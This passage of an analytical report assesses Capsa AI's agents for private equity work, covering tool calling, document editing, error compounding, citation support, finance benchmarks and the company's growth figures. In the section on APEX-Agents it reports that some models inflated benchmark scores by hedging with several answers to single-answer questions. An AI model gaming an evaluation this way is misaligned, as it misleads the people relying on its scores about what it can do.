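| Expected savings | 1.4 | 0 |
| EBITDA | 11.4 | 9.5 |
| Net debt ÷ EBITDA | 4.0 | 4.8 |

If the bank could demand repayment whenever the ratio exceeded 4.5, the deal would look safe under the seller's definition but break the loan terms under the bank's.

A language model writes an answer such as 4.8 the same way it writes words, by predicting what comes next. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) lists exact arithmetic on large numbers as a known weakness. It is safer for the model to write a line of code, `(52.0 - 6.4) / 9.5`, and let a computer run it. With Anthropic's code tool, for example, the response includes both the commands and their results, so a reviewer can see which numbers went into the calculation.

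But the code will divide by 11.4 just as precisely. The agent has to identify that there are two definitions and use the one that fits the question, and a memo should give the ratio with its definition. A deal team that checks only the arithmetic would not catch the use of the wrong definition.

### Code that can pause and resume

Capsa AI also built its own system for running code, which can be "interrupted and resumed mid-execution for programmatic tool calling". In Anthropic's version of this, according to its documentation, the model writes a program in which each tool is a function. When the program calls a function such as a database query, it pauses while the customer's own software runs the query. The program then continues from the same line with the result.

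This way, the model runs fewer times. In an example from Anthropic's *programmatic tool calling*, a manager wants to know which of 20 employees have overspent their budgets. With ordinary tool calls, the model makes 20 requests and reads thousands of expense items. If the model writes code instead, one script looks up all 20 employees and returns only the names of those over the limit. Anthropic reports that adding the method to basic search tools raised performance on web research tests by an average of 11% and cut input by 24%.

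*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tested the approach more widely. Of 14 models, 11 did at least as well with code as with one-at-a-time calls, and the three that did worse were older GPT models. Code made no difference on short chains of calls but scored 18.8 percentage points higher on chains of 12 or more. Ordinary calling also failed outright on wide tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped making calls when a task needed more than about 70, while programs completed all 100. This limit matters to a deal team that wants to check a hundred customer contracts for the same clause.

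An even freer design gives the agent a command line, from which it can run any program. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of agents for office work, found that this design produced the best results at the lowest cost. The study still recommends programmatic calling for firms whose security rules limit agents to an approved list of actions, which probably includes most private equity firms. Capsa AI's design may give up some performance for control over what its agents can do.

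### Editing Word, Excel and PowerPoint files

Capsa AI's agents can write and edit in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and email, and the company has built a document editor for people to work on the same drafts. Editing an existing Word document is tricky because the file is a ZIP archive of XML, a text format full of labels. *WordInferBench* (2026) describes agents that unzipped a document, changed the XML and zipped it up again. Sometimes the software they used renamed a label in one place but not in others, and Word then failed to open the file or dropped the edit without warning. Another agent chose the wrong numerical code for a chart, which would have added lines between the points of a plain scatter plot.

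*DocOps* (2026) found a similar pattern across several file types. Agents often made edits that looked right where they were made but damaged formulas, validation rules or tables elsewhere in the file. In a deal model, an agent might replace a formula with its current value. The sheet would look the same, but the debt forecast would no longer update when someone changed the interest rate.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much models damage documents over many edits. The researchers gave 19 models pairs of opposite instructions, such as splitting a ledger into one file per expense category, then merging the files back in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and results for earnings statements were among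 the weaker ones. Giving four of the models file and code tools lowered their scores by about 6 points.

These numbers are weak evidence of Capsa AI's current error rate, because newer models have replaced the three best performers and the tools were basic. The tasks were also harder than ordinary memo writing, since many involved reorganising the whole document. The results are still a good reason to have agents make small edits that a person can see and undo, instead of producing a fresh copy each time. A purpose-built editor makes this easier, but Capsa AI has published no tests of its own.

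Kroll's *AI Agents in Excel* (2026) predicts that agents will let a wider range of people build and question financial models. Some of them will be less able to spot a broken model.

### What the agents do at each stage of a deal

Oezduezenciler aims to build a platform that "encodes how a fund thinks and operates and then executes on it", according to Tech.eu. The evidence that customers already use it this way is stronger for due diligence than for the other stages.

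| Stage | A typical task for an agent | Evidence for Capsa AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Compare new companies with the fund's criteria | A plan in 2024; a supported use in the 2026 company statement |
| Due diligence | Extract figures, profile the company, list warning signs | Investors described customers' use in 2024 |
| Portfolio monitoring | Compare monthly accounts with the forecast | A plan in 2024; a supported use in the 2026 company statement |
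| Back office | Reconcile spending with the budget | The 2026 company statement only |

In 2024, customers were already using the software to screen documents and do other due diligence work, according to Finegan. Espinosa's post described sourcing and portfolio management only as plans.

Capsa AI's job advert *AI Consultant* (June 2026) is for someone to find uses for the product in sourcing, due diligence and portfolio monitoring, and to connect it to customers' own databases and to FactSet, a supplier of financial data. It doesn't mention the back office, which the company included in its statement in Pulse 2.0. In another advert, *Head of Product*, Capsa AI claims that funds' deal teams use the software every day, but doesn't say for which tasks.

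Having the agents work without supervision is still a goal. Capsa's profile on the job site Built In describes a future in which investors encode their strategy and the system sources deals and monitors the market by itself, a much larger task than drafting a company profile on request. The company's statement also says the new funding will pay for, among other things, further abilities to handle multistep tasks.

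Other suppliers give more detail about everyday tasks. Rogo's *What's New* (2026) describes agents for a standard review of a sales document, a weekly portfolio update or a screen of possible targets, each built on the firm's own templates. Carta's *The future of private capital operations is here* describes back-office tasks such as comparing cash spending with the annual budget, preparing slides for a fund's annual meeting and simulating how the proceeds of a sale would be divided among shareholders. These are advertisements too, but a fund manager could use them as a list of tasks to try on Capsa AI.

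### How errors build up

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. A 20-step task therefore succeeds about 36% of the time if each step has a 95% chance of success, and about 82% of the time if each has a 99% chance.

Checks can greatly improve this. Suppose a check catches a share c of errors, never rejects correct work, and allows one retry with the same chance of success, p. Each step then succeeds with probability p + (1 − p) × c × p. If the check catches 80% of errors, the 20-step task succeeds 79% of the time instead of 36%. A perfect check would raise that to 95%.

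*The Horizon Gap* reports that models are unreliable at correcting their own work without outside evidence. It describes a comparison of older models in which the strongest fixed only 16.7% of its own errors. At that rate, the 20-step task would succeed 43% of the time. Tests against something outside the model work better. A program can confirm that a balance sheet balances, that regional sales add up to the total, or that a quoted number is on the cited page, though none of these tests would catch the wrong definition of EBITDA.

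An agent also has to detect a failure before it can retry. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared single agents with systems in which one agent delegates to another. When a website blocked access, single agents still answered about 73% of the questions correctly, while the delegating systems answered 52–54% correctly. The study's likely explanation is that the lead agent received only the other agent's final response, with no record of the failed visit. In a data room, a file that won't open could similarly be left out of the analysis unnoticed.

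Splitting up work is still useful, and *LEAD* (2026) found it essential for keeping long sequences of simple steps on track. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* had a model compute MD5, a kind of file fingerprint, through a chain of 196 dependent steps. If each step were 95% accurate, the chance of finishing without an error would be about one in 23,000. The researchers made the chain reliable by having the model repeat each basic operation and compare the answers. That works when an operation has one exact answer, which is true of a sum but not of a judgement about whether a supplier is a serious risk.

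Real steps aren't independent, however, and *The Horizon Gap* calls the simple formula "a useful null model" rather than a confirmed law. Models tend to make more mistakes when their input contains their earlier ones. A rough manual count in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found signs of this in about 20% of failures on a test of general research questions, 33% on simulated shopping and 48% on simulated household tasks.

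This clustering can make the share of flawless runs higher than the formula predicts. Across 100 tasks of 20 steps, an error rate of 5% per step produces 100 errors. If the errors are spread at random, about 36 tasks have none. If ten tasks have ten errors each, the other 90 have none. The survey describes something like this in a test where agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered. The results from Laban and colleagues also differ from the formula's predictions. If GPT-5.4 had lost the same share of a document in every pair of edits as in the first, it would have kept 56% of the content, but it kept 71.5%.

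One good demonstration is weak evidence that an agent is reliable, so a fund manager testing one should run the same task many times and look at the worst results as well as the average.

### Citations that do not support the sentence

Capsa AI says its citations let users quickly review the source of "any AI generated statement". A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, is about something else, or is about the right subject but doesn't support the sentence.

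AI systems that search the web sometimes invent sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of cited web addresses were made up. A platform with its own index can prevent this almost entirely, because its software can reject any citation that doesn't match an indexed document. It is much harder to check automatically whether the document supports the claim.

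Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested all three kinds of failure. The researchers, who work at PwC, had 14 models answer research questions from the web, then used another model to compare each sentence with the page it cited. These are five of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
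| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The pages GPT-5.4 cites support its claims less than half the time, but a reader who clicks on a citation and finds a working page on the right topic may well not check further. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, letting the models do more research, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links stayed valid and relevant.

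The scoring was strict. A claim failed if the page contradicted it or left it uncertain, so an unsupported claim could still be true. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to every uncited sentence before it, possibly including some it wasn't meant to cover. Other tests have produced higher scores. The study of invented references mentions one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%. Onweller and colleagues also left out systems that search private documents, and all the models in the table have successors. Their distinction between a relevant page and a supporting one still applies to Capsa AI, though their percentages don't.

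The errors often enter when an agent combines material from several places. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced them through three multi-agent research systems. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of their sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0% of its sampled sentences. The agent that assembled AI-Q's final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors. About 31% of those were claims that its material didn't support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

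The researchers told the assembling agent not to use uncited information and gave it original extracts instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised the share of claims fully supported by their citations by 5 points, with no loss of quality. The improvement is modest, and the automatic judge matched human reviewers on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences, but the method is sensible for a fund. An agent writing a memo is less likely to turn "may cancel on six months' notice" into "has a six-month contract" if it works from the supplier contract's own wording.

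Calculated figures need a different kind of citation. No document in the dental case contains the ratio 4.8, so a link to page 30 of the loan agreement would support only part of the calculation. A useful citation would link to the borrowing, the cash, each item in EBITDA and the formula that combines them. Capsa AI runs code and tracks citations, so it could offer such citations, but it hasn't said whether it does.

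### Human approval of each figure

73 Strings, which sells software for valuing and monitoring private investments, takes a stricter approach to one narrow task: collecting figures such as revenue, EBITDA, cash and debt from the reports of companies a fund owns. It launched its Extraction Agent for this task in November 2026. According to Bacudo (2026), in *73 Strings launches AI tool for private markets reporting*, the software links every figure to its source, flags anomalies and low-confidence values, and saves nothing until a person approves it. It also records users' corrections and applies them in later reporting periods.

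This works for figures because there are few of them and each is quick to check. A fund with 20 companies and four figures for each has 80 figures to approve per quarter, which takes under half an hour at 20 seconds each. A memo with 300 factual sentences would take five hours at a minute each, which could use up much of the time the agent saved. Capsa AI's published material describes citations that users can review, but no step that requires them to do so.

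Compulsory approval doesn't guarantee careful reading either. Bacudo describes users amending individual figures and then approving "the final dataset", so one click may cover all 80. Users may check the values flagged as doubtful and skim the rest. Someone who checks the distributor's EBITDA of £11.4 million against the sales document will find an exact match and approve it, even if the fund needed the bank's figure of £9.5 million. If the software then applies a mistaken choice to later periods, the approved error will recur each quarter.

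For a memo, it makes more sense to concentrate the checking on numbers that affect the price or the loan terms. A deal team could require a named person to approve each of those numbers and its definition. The team could then check a random sample of the other sentences. If several of those sentences are unsupported, someone has to check the whole memo against its sources.

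## How well does AI do this kind of work?

The leading public tests of AI on finance work score language models, usually running in general-purpose agent software, and their results don't include Capsa AI's product. The main performance claim for the product comes from two of the company's investors. In August 2024, Finegan wrote that customers who used it for due diligence "reported an average due diligence time saving of 20%" and gave it a 90% satisfaction score. A month later, Espinosa repeated the 20% figure and attributed it to early users. The two posts share several identical sentences about the product, so both writers probably got the figure from the company.

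Neither writer gives the number of customers or says whether anyone timed the work. It is also unclear whether the 20% saving allows for the hours customers spent checking the software's output. Capsa AI estimated that repetitive tasks take up to 25% of working time, and both posts put their cost at £50,000 per person a year. If the saving applies only to those tasks, it is at most 5% of working time, which is three hours in a 60-hour week, or £10,000 a year. It would be larger if it applies to all due diligence. The product and the models it runs on have changed a great deal since 2024, so the current saving could be well above or below 20%.

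People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025 the research group METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks and chose at random which ones they could use AI for. Afterwards the programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with it. Those AI tools are long out of date and due diligence is different from programming, but the trial still gives fund managers a good reason to ask a supplier for measurements of time spent on tasks instead of customers' impressions.

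### Questions about public companies

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of marking them. An early one for finance, FinanceBench (2023), consisted of questions about the published accounts of listed companies. In *DeepFinance*, Hahn, Shibata and colleagues (2026) dismiss these questions as too easy and unlike the work firms hire analysts to do. After FinanceBench, the testing company Vals AI built a harder test. OpenAI's o3 was the best model on it at first, scoring 48.3%, according to The Decoder.

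A later version, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), has 927 questions at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. One asks the agent to rank large US banks by how much capital they hold above the regulatory minimum. The agent has two hours and six tools, including a calculator and a search of US company filings. Vals AI scores models only on 450 questions it keeps private, so that the models can't have learned the answers in training.

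Three language models grade each answer against a list of checks. Some checks are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers the answer must include, and an answer that fails one gets zero. By late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 65.4%. When an answer had to pass every check to count, the best score was 55.8%.

The leading scores varied widely by type of question:

| Type of question | Best score |
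|---|---|
| Analysing a company's earnings | 84.8% |
| Adjusting reported figures | 60.5% |
| Valuing a company against similar listed companies | 52.0% |
| Working out what buyers paid in past acquisitions | 49.8% |
| Building a financial model | 34.5% |

AI models are best at finding and summarising published figures and worst at valuation and financial modelling, which are closer to what a private equity firm does when it decides on a price. These tasks require figures from several documents that treat the same item differently, so the models have more chances to make mistakes.

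The cheapest models scored surprisingly close to the leader. GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 57.9% at about $0.10 a question, while Gemini 4 Argon cost $4.38 a question. Capsa AI says it can switch between models, so it may make sense for it to send routine lookups to a cheap model and spend more on hard questions. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the test, and the archived results don't include the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

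### Building the spreadsheet

Each task in Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) would take an expert at least five hours. In one, an associate at a private equity firm must use a software company's customer data to calculate how much revenue the company keeps, gains and loses each year. Others involve a leveraged buyout model, a spreadsheet that projects the return on a company bought partly with borrowed money. The AI agent starts with either a template or an empty workbook.

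Claude Fable 5.1 led in October 2026 with 76.7%, closely followed by two other Claude models and Gemini 4 Argon. Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of data rooms but only 70% on leveraged buyout models. A buyout model is a long chain of calculations, so a wrong interest rate near the start changes the debt, the cash and the final return. A mistake in a summary is less likely to affect the rest.

Fable 5.1 passed 89% of the formula checks but only 64% of the number checks when it built workbooks from scratch. A formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even if one of those cells contains a wrong number. So a financial model can look sound to a deal team checking its formulas and still give the wrong price.

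The best score for financial modelling was 34.5% on one Vals AI test and 76.7% on the other. The tests used different tasks and conditions, so neither score is a general success rate for AI in financial modelling. In the first test, the agent had to find the inputs itself and could lose all credit for one wrong figure. In the second, it received the source files and could earn credit for each part it got right.

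### Deals with conflicting documents

DeepFinance is closer to private equity work. Hahn and colleagues built 21 tasks from anonymised real data, with help from professionals who had worked at banks such as J.P. Morgan and UBS. A task would take a person 27.1 hours on average. Each has a data room of about 19 files, which may include accounts, emails, draft contracts and committee minutes that contradict one another. Experts wrote an average of 84 marking criteria per task, covering the answer, the evidence the agent used and the judgements it made.

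One task concerns a company called Corliss, whose seller wants $50.5 million at completion and another $3 million later if two parts go into production. The investment committee meets that afternoon, and the agent has to recommend a price from 18 files. The experts' solution starts with sustainable EBITDA of $7.52 million, the profit they expect to last. It multiplies this by 8.735, the middle ratio of company value to EBITDA among similar businesses:

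7.52 × 8.735 ≈ $65.7 million

Subtracting $11.3 million of net debt and a $0.5 million adjustment for working capital (money tied up in day-to-day operations) leaves $53.9 million for the shares. The experts recommend offering $50.8 million in cash, with no later payment.

The records also support a 2025 EBITDA of $7.18 million for Corliss, before any decision about which customer programmes to count. An agent that used this figure could do every later step correctly and still value the company about $3 million too low.

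GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 57.6% of the criteria at a cost of $6.73 per task. With only 21 tasks, the margin of error is wide (49.5% to 66.2%), and the next three models did not differ significantly from it. The score also doesn't show how much of the work was fit to use, because one early mistake can cause a model to fail dozens of criteria, and a memo that meets most of them may still recommend the wrong price.

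The failures resemble the one in the dental-supplies case, where the arithmetic was correct but the definition of EBITDA was wrong. In a lending task, agents used the wrong earnings subtotal to calculate how much a company could borrow. In a task about drug royalties, they applied the payment rules correctly to a forecast that left out a sales channel. In an acquisition task, the buyer had the right to choose the closing date, and moving it would have lowered the required offer by $1.25 million. Several leading models noticed this right in the documents, but they missed the saving in every attempt.

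This last failure is a problem for any product that sells access to a firm's records. The agents had found the relevant clause but did not recognise that it was worth money, so better search would not have helped.

Comparing the same models across the three tests shows how much the choice of test affects the ranking:

| Model | Finance questions | Excel models | DeepFinance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.4% | 75.2% | 41.4% |
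| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.9% | 76.7% | 45.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.6% | 75.9% | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58.1% | 75.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.5% | 71.7% | 57.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52.0% | 70.8% | 54.3% |

Gemini 4 Argon ranks first of the six models on finance questions but last on DeepFinance, while GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on the questions and first on DeepFinance. The software used to run the models may explain part of this difference. In DeepFinance, the Claude and GPT models ran in their makers' own agent programs, while Gemini ran in OpenCode, a third-party program.

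### Why some scores reach 84%

Mercor, a company that creates expert-written tasks for AI laboratories, runs a larger test of professional work. The original version had 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The tasks were set in 33 simulated workplaces, which averaged more than 160 files each, according to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*. The first results, in *APEX-Agents* (2026), were poor. In January the best model completed 24.0% of all tasks at the first attempt, and no model completed more than 27.3% of the banking tasks.

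By November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.1%. Models improved a great deal over those ten months, but Mercor also revised the test. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) explains that some models had been raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one. For example, an agent that valued a company using both the average and the median of a set of ratios could pass if either was right, whereas a banker would have to choose one.

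Mercor cut the test to 240 tasks, told models not to hedge and stopped giving credit for hedged answers. It also added missing information to the files so that every task had one correct answer, which raised scores overall. Claude Fable 5.1 then led with 68.6%. The 24.0% and the 84.2% therefore come from different tests, and the difference between them overstates the progress.

The tasks in Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* are also much smaller than those in DeepFinance. They average just under four marking criteria each, and 206 of the 240 require only a text answer. An agent that does well on tasks of this size could be very useful for answering a partner's questions about a deal but might still fail at a week-long investigation.

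Mercor also ran each model on the same tasks four times. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, solving 56.3% of tasks in all four runs. If each attempt had an independent 68.6% chance of success, only about 22% of tasks (0.686⁴) would be solved all four times, so failures cluster on certain tasks. A fund manager could therefore use repeated trials to learn which jobs the software does reliably.

Results were inconsistent partly because agents didn't always look for a firm's own conventions. Mercor had put these in emails, chats and older documents, as a real firm might, and told the models that such information was there. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, although both did much better when they searched. Capsa AI could address this by making its platform always search the firm's earlier memos and emails. If the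 platform does this, it would have a real advantage over a model used on its own.

In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and Chaudhary (2026) worked with 502 investment bankers on tasks that take up to 21 hours and end in several files, such as an Excel model and a slide deck. They found that AI agents had trouble keeping those files consistent. For example, a deck might show a different profit figure from the Excel model behind it.

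Legal work is harder still. Mercor's list includes a test by Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, with 1,749 legal tasks that end in documents such as memos and marked-up contracts. The best score is 27.4%. In July 2026, *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence* (Pereyra, 2026) announced an extension of the test to the legal investigation of companies before a merger or acquisition. The low score matters for Capsa AI because its early customers used its product to review contracts, though lawyers' tasks are often harder than finding a termination clause.

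### Judging a whole project

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, and in its first version, experienced professionals chose between AI-written work and work by other professionals. Business Ghana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range* describes one case, in which investment bankers compared overviews of the competitors in last-mile delivery. In Mercor's November list, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 88.3% on the public GDPval tasks. It scores 75.8% on a version that Mercor extended with 132 new tasks. The new tasks may be harder, or models may have gained from seeing the public ones. Finance is a small part of both versions.

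Professional analysts still scored higher than AI in a test of complete financial research reports. *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a buyer's guide from the research software supplier AllMind, gives the analysts' reports 2.84 on a four-point scale and the AI reports 2.31.

The Remote Labor Index is stricter than tests that give partial credit. It tests agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, and an agent succeeds only if reviewers judge its work at least as good as the freelancer's. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the model of the same name, about twice the score of the other models in the same table.

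A question-and-answer test can give credit for nine correct figures out of ten, but a client needs a complete set of files that open, agree with one another and follow the brief, and may have no use for work that is nearly right. Judging whole projects also covers details that nobody thinks to write a question about, such as a sensible layout. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is therefore strong evidence that agents have become better at finishing projects, and a fund that tried one in 2025 and gave up should probably try again.

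But most of the projects are in fields such as design, video, audio and architecture, where a reviewer can often see or hear whether the result is good. An investment memo can look excellent and still contain the wrong earnings figure.

### Scores for models and scores for products

Capsa AI's customers use models through its search, agent and editing software, so public model scores are only a rough guide to the results they will get. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of professional investment research, found that the tools around a model affect results as much as the model does. Capsa AI's software could make a model perform well above its public score, or below it.

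Bustamante and Provost report in *Why General AI Falls Short in Finance* that their company's product, Fintool, scored 90% on an earlier Vals AI finance test, compared with 55.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fintool specialises in the public filings the test covers, so the result is weak evidence for products that search private emails and memos.

F2, a direct rival of Capsa AI in private credit, claims 95.25% accuracy on a general test of spreadsheet tasks and up to 60% better performance than generic agents, according to AlleyWatch's *F2 Raises $14M to Eliminate the Manual Bottleneck Slowing Private Credit Deal* (2026). The spreadsheet score can't show whether F2 chooses the right EBITDA for a loan. The 60% figure is hard to interpret without knowing which agents F2 was compared with and on what tasks.

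### Time saved after checking

The consultancy Deloitte claims the largest time saving. *AI and the future of private market investing*, by Chollet, Zatorski and O'Mahony, reports that the firm's client projects have cut the time to produce a risk memo by up to 90%, often from eight days to one. Separate agents read the accounting report, the contracts and the environmental disclosures, and another agent combines their findings.

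Deloitte, which sells such projects, doesn't say how many clients it had, how they measured the time or whether the faster memos were as good, and "up to" describes the best case. The same article cites an estimate that 95% of companies' AI initiatives fail to produce a measurable return. Even if the work did fall from eight days to one, that would shorten a 60-day investigation by at most 12%, and it wouldn't shorten it at all if the deal team was still waiting for its lawyers.

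Experiments that randomly assign who uses AI are much better evidence. In 2023, researchers gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic business tasks, with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. On product development tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work, took 25.1% less time and received higher marks for quality. But when asked to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, based on a spreadsheet and interview notes, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

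Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 and might well solve the brand problem. The experiment is still relevant because, much as in DeepFinance, numbers and notes conflicted and someone had to work out which to trust. It also shows that time and quality need to be measured separately, since people can finish sooner with a worse answer.

Checking determines how much of the time saved remains. Suppose a task takes H hours by hand and checking an AI draft takes R hours. A share p of drafts are good enough to use, and someone does the rest again from scratch. The average saving per task is:

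p × H − R

An average DeepFinance task takes 27.1 hours. If a proper check of an AI draft takes eight hours, a firm saves an average of 5.6 hours per task, or about 20%, when half the drafts are usable, and 13.7 hours, or about half, when 80% are usable. If fewer than 30% are usable, the firm loses time. These shares are invented, but they show that software can fail on half its tasks and still save 20% of the time, as long as someone notices the failures.

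A firm could also increase the saving by checking less. Cutting the check from eight hours to two adds six hours to the saving, and the formula leaves out the effect of any missed errors. This is another reason to be wary of a time figure without a measure of quality.

### How a fund's work differs from the tests

The data rooms in DeepFinance hold about 19 files each, while a real one may hold thousands. The tasks were also checked to confirm that the files contain enough information to complete them. A real seller may leave out an important contract, and the best response is then to ask for it. Some test builders avoid confidential records altogether. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) uses an artificial data room, including credit memos and committee minutes, written so that the origin of every fact is known. That makes marking reliable, but the files are tidier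 than real records such as a decade of partners' emails.

Another test, by the company Halluminate, draws its 88 problems from anonymised private transactions, according to AI Engineer's *Halluminate*. Its records are closer to those used in real deals, but Hahn and colleagues point out that it grades only the final output, so an agent can score well even if nobody could trace its numbers.

The tests are harder than real work in one respect. Agents in DeepFinance had no way to get clarification, while an analyst at a fund can ask a partner which definition of EBITDA to use. A product that prompts users for clarification at the right moment could do much better than its model's test score suggests.

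The biggest difference is that a test needs answers someone can mark. A committee can check the dental distributor's supplier contract, but nobody can look up whether the supplier will cancel it, whether the managers are honest or whether a competitor will open nearby next year. Experts can mark the reasoning about such questions, as they did in DeepFinance, though other experts might have offered a different price for Corliss.

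A fund manager can get a better estimate from its own closed deals. It could give the software a past deal's original data room, without the final memo or any later files, and compare the resulting draft with the deal team's memo and the deal's outcome. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) describes a useful way to grade the drafts. Four agents wrote memos of 900–1,200 words from fixed sets of documents, an automatic checker compared each claim with the same documents, and people then audited the checker. A model's training data may include how a well-known company turned out, which complicates testing on old deals.

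### Would more memos mean better investments?

A mid-sized private equity firm typically logs more than 600 investment opportunities a year and can examine fewer than half of them closely, according to Chollet and colleagues. AI could screen all of them. Suppose 12 of 600 would be good investments. If the firm picked 300 to examine at random, it would see six of the good ones on average. An AI agent that recommended 80% of the good ones and 5% of the others would give the partners about 39 companies to examine, including about ten good ones.

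The benefit depends heavily on the error rate. If the agent wrongly recommended 20% of the bad companies, the partners would receive about 128 recommendations, still with only ten good ones. Each would come with a well-written memo, which could make the bad ones harder to reject. The firm would also have to buy the good companies at a good price. If several bidders find the same business using similar software, the seller may get most of the benefit.

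Both of Capsa AI's early investors wrote in 2024 that the product helps customers "drive increased fund returns". Nobody could have known this, because the product was only months old and funds usually own companies for much longer than that. Even by December 2026, customers will have sold few, if any, of the companies they bought after analysing them with it. The benchmarks and time savings described above don't measure returns.

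A study that did so would need a lot of deals, because returns vary so much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between firms with and without AI, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need roughly this many deals in each group:

n ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary from deal to deal, and d is the average difference AI makes. Suppose investors usually get back twice their money, with a standard deviation of 1.5 times the money invested, and AI raises the average from 2.0 to 2.2 times. Detecting that improvement, which would be impressive for software, would take about 900 deals in each group. At four deals a year per firm, each group would need 45 firms investing for five years, then several more years for them to sell the companies.

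Firms also choose whether to buy AI, and those that do may have more money, better records or more ambitious partners, any of which could improve their returns without the software. A fair comparison would have to account for these differences, or assign the software to some deals and not others.

A single firm can learn something sooner by comparing its memos with what later happened. Before each committee meeting, it could record which risks the deal team found, which ones only the software found, and each one's forecast of next year's profit. Within a year or two, the monthly accounts of the companies it bought would show which warnings were right. The firm could often follow the companies it turned down too, through published accounts and news, to see whether the software's warnings had led it to reject bad deals or good ones.

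## What do the company's own figures show?

Capsa AI has published no tests of its software's accuracy, but it has given the press several figures about its sales and how much customers use the product. The Next Web pointed out that the growth figures are all the company's own. Pulse 2.0 has the fullest list:

| Measure | Capsa AI's figure | How to calculate it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
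| Growth in annual recurring revenue (ARR) | 14-fold in a year | ARR now ÷ ARR a year ago | ARR at either date |
| Renewal rate | 100% of "eligible customers in its target market" | Customers who renewed ÷ customers due to renew | How many were due, and what other customers did |
| Net dollar retention | Above 122% | What last year's customers pay now ÷ what they paid a year ago | How many customers it had a year ago |
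| Multiyear share | More than half | ARR on contracts longer than a year ÷ total booked ARR | Contract lengths and any right to leave early |
| Weekly use | About 70% | People who used the software in a week ÷ all users | Who counts as a user |
| Daily use | About 40% | People who used it in a day ÷ all users | The same |
| Paid trials lost to a competitor | None | A count | How many trials it ran, and how many ended without a sale |

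The biggest gaps in Capsa AI's figures are ARR itself, the number of customers, and churn (the share of customers or revenue a company loses) outside the target market. Fund managers' secrecy can explain why Capsa AI names no customers, but the company could still give a count. Its rival F2 has over 100 funds and banks on its platform, according to AlleyWatch.

### Growth from an unknown base

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of the subscription contracts in force on a given date. A company with two customers paying $50,000 each needs 26 more at the same price to grow its ARR 14-fold, which is a good year for a start-up. A company with 100 such customers would need 1,300 more, which would be extraordinary.

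Capsa AI had 14 employees in June 2026 and its ARR had grown 14-fold in a year, so its ARR per employee equals its total ARR a year earlier. If that earlier ARR was $50,000, the company now has $700,000, or $50,000 per employee, which would not cover their pay. If it was $1 million, the company now has $14 million, or $1 million per employee, which few software companies of any size reach. The real figure is probably between the two.

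Software investors have long used the rule of thumb that a very successful start-up, after reaching about $2 million of annual recurring revenue (ARR), triples it each year for two years and then doubles it each year for three. Some AI companies have grown much faster. Capsa AI's fourteen-fold growth is well above the rule, but the rule only applies once a company has a few million dollars of ARR, and Capsa AI may have started with far less.

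Some press reports turned the figure into revenue growth, which is different. A customer who signs a $120,000-a-year contract on 1 June adds $120,000 to ARR that day but only $10,000 to revenue by the end of the month. If ARR rises at a steady rate from 100 to 1,400 over a year, revenue for that year is:

100 × (14 − 1) / ln 14 ≈ 493

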